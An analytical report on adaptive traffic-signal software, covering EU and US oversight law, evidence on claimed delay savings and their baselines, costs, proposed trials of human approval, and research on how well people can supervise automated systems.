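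All the data are synthetic. Mushkani presents the results as estimates of relative effects, not a forecast for any city, and gives no margins of error. The average pedestrian wait of 54.6 seconds also seems inconsistent with the fallback as described. If no pedestrian red lasts longer than 60 seconds, someone who arrives at random during a red should wait at most 30 seconds on average. The figure may combine waits at several crossings, or the fallback may have run for only part of the time.

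The larger problem is that the fallback is designed to favour pedestrians. It gives them a green in every cycle, so their shorter waits are unsurprising. The simulation provides a useful rough estimate of how much this delays drivers, but a city could get the same result by installing the fallback permanently, without ever having an override.

The simulation also involved no human decisions, since the program compared the monitors' readings with their thresholds and switched modes by itself. Mushkani in effect tested a guard with a social threshold, which supporters of fixed limits would be happy to adopt. There is no evidence yet on whether a civic board would notice harms that the monitors missed, or use its power wisely.

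Mushkani's heating simulation comes closer to testing a person's judgement. In it, a community centre turns its heating down at 20:00, although older people are there until 22:00. Staff can tell the system that the building is still occupied, a fact missing from the schedule. This removes two hours of discomfort and adds about 1 per cent to the day's energy use. A board that knew about an evening class near a crossing might supply similar information for traffic signals.

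### When traffic software counts as high-risk in Europe

Mushkani argues that existing laws call for human oversight but don't specify who outside the operator may interrupt a system, or on what evidence. This claim can be checked against the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists many of these systems. Point 2 of the Annex, on critical infrastructure, covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*.

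Some self-tuning signals may fall outside the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Act's explanatory recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people. The learned speed-limit policy on Interstate 24 would clearly count as AI, but SCOOT or a basic max-pressure controller might not, even though either can keep a pedestrian waiting as long as a signal that does count.

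For software that does count, the dispute is about the meaning of "safety component". The European Union amended the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and service efficiency, but under the next paragraph any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies.

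Speed-limit signs that warn drivers of a queue probably qualify, because their purpose is to prevent crashes. Software that retimes traffic lights is much harder to classify, because the answer depends on how directly a failure has to endanger somebody. Its supplier can argue that the software only reduces delay, and that a separate roadside controller prevents conflicting greens, so a failure would make the junction slow but not dangerous. An opponent can reply that people left on red for several minutes will start to cross anyway, and that a blocked junction holds up ambulances.

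An older recital supports the supplier's position. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, the guard at a junction would be a safety component, but the learned policy would not. Since a guard is usually a simple fixed rule, it might not count as AI, in which case the Act's high-risk duties would apply to neither the guard nor the policy.

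The provider also has some influence over whether its system counts as high-risk. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the amendments, state that the provider determines a system's intended purpose. A company that markets its software as reducing congestion is more likely to stay outside the high-risk category than one that advertises fewer collisions.

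Informed readers still differ on whether systems that optimise traffic signals count as high-risk. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from a European partnership for intelligent transport, lists traffic management infrastructure as a high-risk example under Annex III, but notes that the new definition excludes performance optimisation. The European Commission's *Draft guidelines high risk* gives practical examples, but they are not exhaustive and may change. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems*, from an Irish law firm, concludes that the Commission has resisted pressure to read the high-risk category broadly. A city may well find that its signal optimiser is not covered.

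The amendments also delayed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Lawyers could disagree about whether a policy's continual relearning counts as a significant design change.

### What high-risk status would require

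Article 14 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can watch it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The operator chooses those people. A duty engineer therefore has roughly the power in Mushkani's first level, without the four-hour limit, but nothing like the powers in the second or third.

Article 15(4) requires suppliers of systems that keep learning while in use to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will feed back into what the system learns. For example, if traffic lights give a side street too little green time, drivers may start to avoid it, and the system could respond to the lower traffic count by giving it even less.

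Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification to an approved system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that a system makes as it keeps learning don't count as substantial if the supplier specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. If the documents said that a signal policy would retrain every week and keep the side road's green between 10 and 40 seconds, the weekly versions could probably run without a new assessment, but a system that began to optimise for something else would need one.

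This argument closely resembles the case for freedom within fixed limits, except that someone else sets the limits. Suppliers of traffic systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. The Act also leaves open how precisely a supplier has to describe a future change, so the description could be broad enough to allow almost anything or narrow enough to make live learning pointless.

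Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in service, following a written plan. Before the 2026 amendments, the Commission was to impose a standard template for that plan. It must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A crossing where everybody waits an extra minute would not normally qualify. If the wait fell mainly on disabled people, somebody might argue that it breached equality law, but they would first need data showing who was waiting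 longer.

### What a resident gets

Three articles treat critical infrastructure, including road traffic, more lightly than the other uses in Annex III:

- Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them. They don't have to do this for traffic systems.
- Under Article 49, suppliers enter most high-risk systems in an EU database. Traffic systems go on a national register instead.
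- Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. This right doesn't cover traffic systems.

The 2026 amendments left all three exemptions in place. The exemption from explaining individual decisions is understandable, because a red light isn't a decision about any one person, and a pedestrian would learn very little from an explanation of a single red. There may also be good security reasons for keeping details of infrastructure out of a widely available database. The exemption from the Article 27 assessment is harder to defend, because signals affect people as groups, and assessing a system beforehand is a sensible way to find out which groups will wait longer.

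A resident can still complain to the national authority that somebody has broken the Act, but a policy that makes pedestrians wait 90 seconds can comply with every article. The Act therefore supports Mushkani's claim about the gap in the law. It gives the operator a way to stop the system and the regulator a way to enforce the rules, while a person at the crossing has to rely on the council, the courts or laws on disability and equality.

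### The American memorandum

Mushkani also cites memorandum M-24-10 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, but the office had replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025, before the paper appeared. The new memorandum requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight with a way to intervene. Agencies must also offer people a remedy or an appeal, and consult the public where appropriate. They must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

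On paper, the memorandum gives the public slightly more than the EU Act gives people affected by traffic systems, but it applies only to AI that federal agencies use themselves. It doesn't cover Boston's signals, which the city runs, or the signs on Interstate 24, which Tennessee runs. National documents on road design are more useful to a pedestrian in an American city. Mushkani notes that the manual on traffic signs and signals and the federal accessibility guidelines set expectations for accessible crossings. Those standards can secure a usable crossing, but they don't let anybody outside the road authority suspend a policy.

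### Delay that moves to the next street

Local vetoes can push delay onto people who had no vote. Suppose a main road has a green light for 45 seconds of a 90-second cycle and lets through 0.5 cars a second while it is green, or 900 cars an hour. Residents win a longer pedestrian stage, which cuts the green to 35 seconds and the capacity to 700 cars an hour. If 850 cars an hour still arrive, 150 of them have to queue or go another way. If all 150 divert to a parallel street that already carries 200 cars an hour and has room for 300, the queue there will grow by 50 cars every hour.

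Mushkani's electricity simulation shows how large such a shift can be. A power shortage forces the network to cut off 76.5 megawatt-hours in a day, with or without the override. The override reduces losses for customers with medical or accessibility needs from 49.7 to 14.2 megawatt-hours and raises everyone else's from 26.8 to 62.3. The disparity ratio falls from 5.61 to 0.69. Many people would approve of this transfer, but the ratio counts it purely as an improvement, even though other customers lose more power. Extra delay on the parallel street for people outside the designated group would also make the ratio look better.

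The traffic simulation doesn't show where the delay occurred. It gives only the mean and median for all vehicles together, so an average increase of six seconds could mean six seconds everywhere or a long queue on one street.

Supporters have a fair reply to part of this. Under Mushkani's proposal, residents can only request a hold, and a city official or a city-wide board decides, so no street has a veto. A hold expires after 30 days, and the fallback must meet service standards for the rest of the network. Mushkani also accepts that the rules need to discourage people from using overrides strategically. Ordinary signal control already shifts delay between streets all day, usually without announcement, while a public hold at least leaves a record of who decided and why.

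That reply works only if the board looks beyond the crossing that prompted the complaint. Before a hold, a city could require an estimate of where the traffic will go. During the hold, it could measure delay on those streets and end the hold early if they got much worse. It would also have to hear from the people who live there, which is difficult in 72 hours, and boards tend to hear most from residents who have the time and confidence to complain. If the street that receives the traffic is poorer than the original one and its residents complain less, an override meant to correct an unfair distribution of waiting could easily create another.

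## How large the gains are and how much of them depends on removing people

The dispute over approvals and vetoes matters less if self-tuning signals save little time, or if they would save nearly as much with an engineer approving their changes. Cities mostly report that delays or journey times fall by 10 to 25 per cent, but a university team that tested one system carefully found it made traffic worse. None of the trials in the table below compared the same software with and without an approval step.

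Tees Valley, in north-east England, uses FUSION, the optimiser that is replacing SCOOT in London. Tees Valley Combined Authority's *More Than Six Months Of Waits Slashed On Tees Valley Roads* (2026) reports a saving of 5,000 travel hours in a year at six monitored sites. One junction on the A174 accounted for 2,780 of those hours, and the other five sites saved between 255 and 715 hours each.

The region also runs a digital twin, a live simulation of the road network that checks for disruption and switches the signals to timing plans people have approved beforehand. *Award-winning Digital Twin Cuts Delays and Improves Bus Reliability for Tees Valley* (2025), published by the system's supplier, Aimsun, reports that the twin cut average travel time by 13.7 per cent.

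Globes' *The solution for Israel's jammed roads* reports that the national road company, Netivei Israel, has installed about 170 adaptive signals, which the company says save an average of 25 seconds per vehicle.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began running Surtrac, a traffic-signal system, at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district in June 2012. At each junction, software works out the best order in which to serve groups of approaching vehicles, as if scheduling jobs on a single machine, and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic it will release. The developers reported that travel times fell by more than 25 per cent and waiting times by 40 per cent. A company was formed in 2015 to sell the system.

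The unfavourable result comes from *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Benekohal, Jeon and colleagues, 2019), which compared six junctions in Champaign, Illinois, with an adaptive system switched on and off.

| Place and date | Sites | Compared with | Result | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang, Beijing, 2026 | Main junctions among 62 | Earlier delay | Average delay down by at least 15% | Beijing Daily cites monitoring but names nobody |
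| Haidian, Beijing, 2026 | 13 | Before the new signals | Speed up about 21%, congestion index down about 19% | Beijing Daily names nobody |
| Tokyo, from 2023 | Some junctions | Not reported | Queues and travel time down about 10% | Police trial, reported by 오 |
| Tees Valley, FUSION, 2025–26 | 6 | Earlier waits | 5,000 hours saved in a year | The authority that bought it |
| Tees Valley, digital twin, July to September 2025 | About 600 interventions | A simulation with no intervention | Average travel time down 13.7% | The project team |
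| Hampshire, after 2022 | Several kinds of junction | SCOOT | Journey times down 3–14% | The supplier, reported by Intertraffic |
| Israel, 2026 | 25 | Not reported | 25 seconds saved per vehicle | The road company |
| Sydney, SCATS | Citywide | Simpler signal control | Time worth about A$3.6 billion a year | An economic estimate |
| Pittsburgh, Surtrac, 2012 | 9 | Earlier signal control | Travel time down by more than 25% | The developers |
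| Champaign, 2017 | 6 | The same junctions with the system off | 5% of cases better, 32% unchanged, 63% worse | University of Illinois |

Most of the people who measured a gain had built, bought or sold the system. Their figures may still be accurate, but this is a reason to look closely at how they obtained them.

### Six junctions in Champaign

The Illinois Department of Transportation installed SynchroGreen, a commercial adaptive system, on Neil Street in 2015. Researchers divided the traffic into 83 cases, each a group of lanes at one time of day, and gave each case an overall rating based on volume, delay and queues. In the first results, 41 per cent of cases had improved since 2013 and 29 per cent had got worse.

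The second comparison was stricter. In February and March 2017 the team filmed the junctions with SynchroGreen off and the signals running the engineers' ordinary time-of-day plans. In April, after the supplier had tuned SynchroGreen for a second time, the team filmed the junctions with it on. Three of 56 cases were better with the system on and 35 were worse. Heavier traffic can't explain this, because volumes were significantly lower in 21 per cent of cases and higher in just 7 per cent. The morning trip north along Neil Street took 45 seconds longer with the system on, and the evening trip south took 52 seconds longer.

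The side street, Kirby Avenue, did not benefit from the main road's losses. In the evening peak, between 40 and 62 per cent of its signal cycles ended with cars still in the queue, even though the main road had spare green time. Benekohal and colleagues traced some of the 35 worse cases to causes such as miscounted traffic, but found no reasonable explanation for 15 of them.

Two Garth Brooks concerts on 29 April tested the system on the kind of event that adaptive control is supposed to handle. Police took over the junction of Neil Street and Kirby Avenue for about an hour and lengthened the cycle by pressing the pedestrian button. Within ten minutes after they left, the green for traffic heading to the concert had dropped from 93 seconds to 15. In some of the following cycles, 5 to 10 seconds of green went unused on the main road. The software didn't reassign this time to the concert traffic,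 but doing so would have let through only a couple more cars per cycle because the street towards the venue was full by then.

SynchroGreen was compared with existing plans that the researchers considered close to the best a conventional system could achieve on that street. Multi-vehicle crashes causing death or injury fell by about a third under SynchroGreen, although the fall was not statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level, and slower traffic may have contributed. The state switched the system off on 5 May 2017, mainly because it was unsure about maintenance and about what would happen if the system failed.

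This result comes from one product on one street nine years ago, so it is weak evidence of how good FUSION is. But it shows that quick adjustment without approval can be worse than an old-fashioned plan that someone has set carefully.

### What makes a gain look larger

The most common problem is a poor baseline. The US Federal Highway Administration reports that adaptive signals improve travel time by more than 10 per cent on average, but by 50 per cent or more where the old timings were particularly outdated. A pilot at four locations around Phoenix, cited by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025), saved "up to" 51 per cent on weekdays.

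Suppose the average delay is 60 seconds under an old fixed plan, 48 under an updated one and 45 under an adaptive system. A city that replaces the old plan with the adaptive system can report a 25 per cent improvement, but updating the fixed plan would have saved 12 of those 15 seconds. Haidian's figures may overstate the benefit of adaptive control in the same way, since Beijing Daily compares the new signals with timings that stay the same all day. Using different fixed plans for rush hour and the middle of the night would also have been an improvement.

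The Hampshire trial used a much better baseline. It compared FUSION with SCOOT, which was already adjusting the lights every few seconds, so the gain of 3 to 14 per cent is correspondingly smaller. According to Intertraffic, the supplier says that the SCOOT model in its comparisons was well calibrated, and that SCOOT began to perform poorly at high flows while FUSION limited delay. An outside evaluator would need to confirm both points.

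Many of the published figures also lack control sites, meaning similar junctions that keep their old signals. Suppose delay falls from 60 to 51 seconds at the new signals and from 60 to 57 at control sites nearby. Three of the nine seconds saved had nothing to do with the software, so the gain is 10 per cent, but without the control sites it would look like 15 per cent.

Seasonal changes in traffic can produce such a fall by themselves. Chaoyang introduced its agents between June and August, and Beijing's schools close for much of that period. If the monitoring compared August with May, part of the 15 per cent fall may be due to the school holidays. The measured gain also depends on the road and the time of day. A driver on Chaoyang Road outside the peak now stops seven or eight times on a round trip past 58 signals, down from 18 or 19, a fall of about 60 per cent. In the wider monitoring,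 stops on main roads fell by 25.2 per cent.

Software that intervenes when traffic is at its worst can also look more effective than it is, because most jams eventually clear on their own. In Tees Valley, buses in disrupted places were moving at 4.3 mph when the digital twin detected a problem and 15.9 mph within 15 minutes of its intervention. Some of that recovery would have happened anyway, so Aimsun simulated the same events without the intervention to obtain the 13.7 per cent figure. This is sensible, but it exaggerates the benefit if the simulated jams last longer than real ones would.

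Better signals may also attract traffic. Suppose 1,000 cars an hour each wait 60 seconds at a junction, and new timings cut the wait to 48. If 100 more drivers an hour then choose that road and the wait rises to 54 seconds, each driver still waits 10 per cent less than before, but total delay at the junction has fallen by only 1 per cent. A count at one junction doesn't show what the new drivers presumably gain by coming, or any drop in traffic on the roads they left.

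Most of these measurements count vehicles, so they miss the effects on pedestrians and cyclists. If 1,000 cars carrying 1,200 people save 5 seconds each, and 400 pedestrians each wait 15 seconds longer, the people in the cars save 6,000 seconds in total and the pedestrians lose 6,000, but a vehicle count shows only the gain. It also misses improvements like those at a junction in Beijing's Xicheng district, where the authorities removed a contraflow lane, widened the cycle lane and improved the left-turn signals. Beijing Daily reports that cycles and other non-motorised traffic moved 50 per cent more efficiently and the accident rate fell by 30 per cent. People designed that scheme, which was beyond the scope of software that only adjusts green times.

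### Two seconds at the A66

Even a simple total can be hard to interpret, as the figures from Tees Valley show. In an earlier statement, *Cutting-Edge Technology Set To Slash Wait Times And Boost Bus Reliability* (2025), Tees Valley Combined Authority reported savings of up to 300 hours at the junction of the A66 and A135, based on 500,000 journeys a year. That is at most about two seconds per journey.

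The authority also said that average daily delay there had fallen by almost a third. If that reduction amounts to two seconds, drivers had been waiting only about seven seconds, which is very little for a busy junction. Half a million journeys a year is only about 1,400 a day. The count may cover only some of the movements through the junction, in which case the true saving could be larger.

The same 300 hours appears again in the 2026 list of savings "over a year". The figure first appeared in a statement about early results, so at least one of the six annual figures was probably a projection.

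Netivei Israel estimates that the signals at Furedeis junction in Israel, which 80,000 vehicles use daily, save 771 hours a day, or about 35 seconds per vehicle. At that rate, the junction saves more time in a week than all six Tees Valley sites save in a year. Sydney's estimate is larger still, at A$3.6 billion a year, or about A$740,000 per signal when spread over all 4,860 traffic signals in New South Wales.

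Heavier traffic explains part of the gap, but the comparisons differ too. Ordinary Israeli signals use timings based on occasional traffic counts, while the Sydney estimate compares SCATS with simpler control that the city largely gave up decades ago. Adding up results one junction at a time can also hide time lost elsewhere. Eitan Silberstein, Netivei Israel's head of traffic technology, warns that saving a driver 30 seconds at one junction achieves nothing if the driver loses them at the next.

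### Sensing, speed and approval

An upgrade usually changes three things together. New cameras or phone data measure traffic more accurately, the software reacts faster, and nobody has to approve its decisions. A city that buys all three gets a single figure for their combined effect.

Invented figures show why the distinction matters:

| Arrangement | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Old plan based on old traffic counts | 60 seconds |
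| New plan based on camera data, approved by an engineer | 52 seconds |
| Software proposes a new plan every 15 minutes, and an engineer approves each one | 48 seconds |
| The same software acts without approval | 47 seconds |

Here the whole upgrade cuts delay by 13 seconds, or 22 per cent, but removing the engineer accounts for only one of those seconds. The true proportions could be very different and vary from street to street.

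Chaoyang introduced better data, faster checks and automatic decisions together, so its figures don't show how much each contributed. Haidian also combined new video coverage with automatic timing. Older results from Los Angeles have the same problem because they compare two complete systems. *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control* reports that adaptive control there cut travel time by 12.7 per cent and delay by 21.4 per cent compared with the city's previous central system.

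None of the 3 to 14 per cent gain in Hampshire can come from removing human approval, because neither SCOOT nor FUSION requires it. The gain must come from FUSION's better model, its data or its broader objective. The Interstate 24 comparison also compared two automatic rules.

The Champaign comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of adaptation, because the same junctions switched between fixed plans and software within a few weeks. But the software both reacted faster and acted without human approval, so the results combine the effect of speed with the effect of removing approval.

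Tokyo's 10 per cent gain came from a trial at selected junctions, and the police plan to keep requiring human approval for unusual jams when they extend the system. A similar result across 8,000 signals would show that a city can keep people in charge of exceptions without losing the gain in ordinary traffic, but not how much more it would gain by removing them.

Researchers could work out some of this in a simulator. Transport for London used one to estimate that SCOOT would reduce delay by 13 per cent at new sites, for about 15 per cent of the cost of street trials, according to ITS International's *TfL expands SCOOT adaptive traffic management*. A researcher could run the same optimiser twice, holding back its changes for five minutes in one run. That would measure how much the wait reduces the gains, but not the value of an engineer's judgement, because a simulated engineer spots only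 the mistakes that the programmer thought of.

Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much the digital twin's 13.7 per cent gain would shrink if an operator had to approve each intervention. Suppose an intervention is useful for 30 minutes and its benefit is spread evenly over that time. If the operator takes three minutes to approve it, a tenth of the benefit is lost and the gain falls to about 12.3 per cent. If the operator is busy with a crash elsewhere and takes 20 minutes, the gain falls to about 4.6 per cent. Approval removes little of the gain when an operator is available to respond quickly, so the number of staff matters more than the approval itself.

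The digital twin chooses from timing plans that people prepared and approved. Aimsun advertises it as running with "no human involvement", but that is true only when it acts. Its results are therefore no evidence that a city gains by letting software write new plans unchecked.

### Staff and running costs

Saving drivers time is a separate benefit from cutting a city's wage bill, and there is little evidence on wages. Beijing Daily gives no number for the police hours or posts that Chaoyang has saved, and Tokyo plans to keep all its control-room staff. In Tees Valley, a programme manager expected "cost savings from reduced staffing of existing systems", as quoted in ITS UK's *Digital Twin automates bus reliability for Tees Valley*, but she said this when the authority chose the system, before it had any results.

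Staffing a control-room desk round the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or five or six people on 37-hour weeks once holidays and sickness are covered. If each person costs £45,000 a year, closing one desk saves about £250,000 a year.

An operator who stops approving changes but still watches the network costs just as much to employ, though they may be able to watch more of it. A city saves the full wage only if it also ends supervision, so a city that counts wages among the benefits of automation should say whether it is giving up approval alone or supervision as well.

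These systems create new work that replaces some of the work they remove. In CIHT's *Beyond the Awards with James Daniels, Managing Director, Aimsun*, Daniels, who manages Aimsun's British business, describes the digital twin as a way for a control centre with limited resources to manage a large network. He says such projects need data scientists, software engineers and specialists in connecting systems, among others, and that operators need training to use the predictions. Data scientists usually cost more than control-room operators, so a small authority may pay a supplier for skills it can't afford to employ.

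Equipment also has to be maintained, and doubts about maintenance helped to end the Champaign trial. Better sensing adds to this work because every camera can fail or need cleaning. However, ITS UK's *Stuck on Red* (2026) argues that Britain's ageing signals already cost more to run than modern ones would. It is a campaign by the industry that would supply the replacements, but it is reasonable to include the cost of repairing the old system in any comparison.

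### What the Tees Valley hours are worth

British authorities value travel time using standard figures published by the government, which are higher for business trips than for leisure. The right average for a junction depends on who drives through it. At an assumed £15 an hour, the Tees Valley saving comes to

5,000 hours × £15 = £75,000 a year

The authority has spent more than £2 million. The time saved at the six junctions alone would take about 27 years to cover that, and the equipment would have been replaced by then. Even with the value of time doubled to £30 an hour, it would take 13 years.

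This comparison is unfair because the £2 million paid for much more than six junctions. It covers the digital twin and FUSION, which runs across 57 co-ordinated sites and 196 traffic signals. If all 57 sites saved as much as the average monitored one, they would save about 47,000 hours a year, worth roughly £710,000, and the savings would cover the £2 million in under three years.

That is probably too generous, since the A174 junction alone accounts for over half the measured saving. The other five monitored sites save an average of 442 hours each. If all 56 other sites saved that much, the total, including the A174 junction, would be about 27,500 hours. That is worth some £413,000 a year and would repay the cost in about five years. Even this may be too high, because it assumes that the unmonitored sites do as well as those five, and Tees Valley Combined Authority describes the places with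 the biggest improvements as congestion hot spots.

Neither estimate includes running costs. In a tender notice, Tees Valley Combined Authority estimates that a further module for the digital twin will cost £1.8 million before tax over two years from July 2026. The estimated benefits also leave out fuel, pollution and bus passengers' time. FUSION could well be good value for Tees Valley, but the published hours don't establish that, or show how much of the benefit comes from running it without human approval.

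### A trial with and without approval

According to ERTICO's *Yunex Traffic delivers digital twin solution for Tees Valley with Aimsun*, the digital twin can act either automatically or with an operator involved. The Tees Valley authority could therefore compare the two modes and largely settle how much of the gain there depends on removing people.

Aimsun plans a similar trial at a few locations. It will randomly assign each disruption to either the preferred strategy or a cautious baseline, then compare conditions 15 minutes later. This will be much better evidence than the simulated 13.7 per cent, but it will test only the strategy. To test the effect of requiring an operator's approval, a trial would need to randomly assign whether each response chosen by the software took effect at once or waited for an operator. Both groups would have the same sensors, software and available plans.

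Operators would sometimes reject a proposal or get to it too late. The analysts would have to count those events, because leaving them out would remove difficult cases from one group but not the other. They should also measure delay for everyone, including pedestrians and people on neighbouring streets, for more than 15 minutes, since a queue can take a while to reach the next junction.

FUSION adjusts the lights continuously, so it has no separate events to assign. The authority could alternate weeks instead, much as Lyft alternated blocks of time. In some weeks an engineer would approve each lasting change to the timings, and in others the software would make these changes without approval. The analysts would discard the first hours after each switch.

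The main difficulty is the number of events. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs roughly

16 × (spread ÷ difference)²

where the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary from one event to the next, and the difference is the smallest effect worth finding. If the spread is 30 percentage points and approval costs 5 points of travel time, each group needs 576 events. The digital twin made about 600 interventions in three months, so the trial would take about six months. If approval costs only 2 points, it would need 3,600 events in each group and would last three years.

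A long trial that found no difference would be useful, because it would mean that operator approval has very little downside for drivers. But it would measure the everyday downside of approval far better than its value in a rare emergency. An operator who prevents one serious failure in 5,000 events would hardly change the average, and a trial of this size might not include such an event.

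## Whether people can supervise a system that keeps changing

An operator who prevents one serious failure in 5,000 events must also monitor 4,999 events that need no action. Psychologists were asking whether people can stay ready for such a failure long before cities bought software that learns. In the classic answer, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes away the easy parts of an operator's job and makes the difficult parts harder. She was writing about process industries, such as chemical plants, with some examples from aircraft.

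### What automation leaves for people to do

Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, but after years of watching a screen, the same operator may repeatedly overshoot and overcorrect, as beginners do.

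Something similar could happen at a traffic signal. Suppose an operator gives a jammed main road 30 more seconds of green, the side street fills up, and the operator then takes back too much green time, so the main road jams again. An operator who is out of practice can't easily tell whether the original fault or the correction caused the second jam. Operators also take over only when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day.

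Operators also need a sense of what is happening when they take over. In manually run plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from software without warning doesn't get that time.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Chaoyang may be in this position now. Its police adjusted lights by hand until 2026, so they probably know what a badly timed junction looks like. Their successors in ten years may never have retimed one. Good results in the first few years are therefore weak evidence about later ones.

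Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor of an automated system "has been given an impossible task". Nobody could check each of the 6,000 decisions SCOOT makes an hour, so an operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Cities buy such software because they expect it to make better decisions than a person would, so when a decision looks wrong to the operator, it isn't obvious whether to trust the operator's judgment or the software.

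### Eighteen experiments on automation that fails

She reasoned mostly from experience in industry. Researchers have since tested parts of her argument by giving people different amounts of automated help with a task, then switching it off without warning. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or also handled later stages.

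The experiments measured such different things that the researchers compared rankings instead of scores. They used Kendall's tau, which shows how consistently two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose systems A, B and C are in order of increasing automation, and after a breakdown people perform best with A, then C, then B. B and C are in the same order in both rankings, while the other two pairs are reversed, so Kendall's τ is (1 − 2) / 3, or −0.33. A value of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse.

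| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as reported by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to help people during normal operation but leave them less able to cope when it stopped. The workload result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, while the other three results met it.

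The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared software that only analysed the situation with software that also helped to choose the action. In those, τ was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. If this is right, choosing the action is what keeps an operator prepared. That would also weaken human approval as a safeguard. Google's Green Light in Boston and the police software in Tokyo both present a ready-made action, so the person who accepts or rejects it has already lost some of the practice. Bainbridge likewise argued that someone who follows advice reacts more slowly and gets no practice in working out what to do.

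The −0.90 is fragile, however, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Tau also measures the order of results, not their size, so −0.34 could mean that people took one second longer to recover or ten minutes longer. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 studies, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. A traffic control room is more complex than most laboratory tasks, and its staff have more experience of their work than the participants had of theirs.

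### Beside SCATS in Dublin

*Algorhythmic governance* (Coletta and Kitchin, 2017), a study of how software manages the daily rhythms of a city, describes one such control room. One of the researchers spent time in Dublin's traffic control centre, where SCATS adjusts the lights, and they also interviewed staff.

The centre is open round the clock. Each operator has three screens and faces a wall of live traffic displays. The police and the bus company have desks in the same room, and at rush hour a local radio station broadcasts from one corner. The centre gets information from 380 cameras, about 800 road sensors, around 1,000 buses, phone calls and social media.

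Operators can override SCATS at a junction, but only within limits that engineers have programmed. If someone tries to set a green or red shorter than the safe minimum, SCATS restores the original setting. The cycle can last from 40 to 130 seconds, but staff rarely let it go outside 60 to 80 because they think a longer cycle would keep pedestrians and side-street traffic waiting too long.

Coletta and Kitchin call this kind of supervision "human-on-the-loop". In practice the operators mostly watch the streets, which avoids part of Bainbridge's impossible task. An operator can see on camera that a broken-down lorry is blocking a lane without knowing whether SCATS has found the best split. Road sensors show only that traffic has stopped, but a bus driver or a caller may know why. The control room is also busy, so operators are less likely to get bored than someone watching a single quiet screen.

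The study is useful evidence about what supervision consists of, but it doesn't show how well supervision works, because it doesn't count the operators' interventions or measure whether traffic improved after them. It finds that operators rely on rules of thumb from experience, which suits a system that behaves much the same from year to year.

### Eight thousand alarms a week

Control rooms also depend on alarms, and a crash on the Washington metro shows how alarms can become useless. On 22 June 2009 a train hit the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 were taken to hospital. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

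The metro's automatic control divided the track into blocks and sent an electrical signal along the rails of each one. In an empty block, the signal reached a receiver at the far end, but a train's wheels diverted it, so the system treated a missing signal as a train. Five days before the crash, technicians replaced a component in one block and then had to raise the transmitter's power. At the higher power, a stray signal leaked through the equipment and made the block appear empty.

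The block then failed to detect almost every train that crossed it for five days. A train going fast enough could roll through into the next block, where the system would detect it again. On 22 June, one train entered slowly, lost its speed command and stopped completely inside the faulty block. The system had no record of it and signalled the train behind to accelerate to 55 mph.

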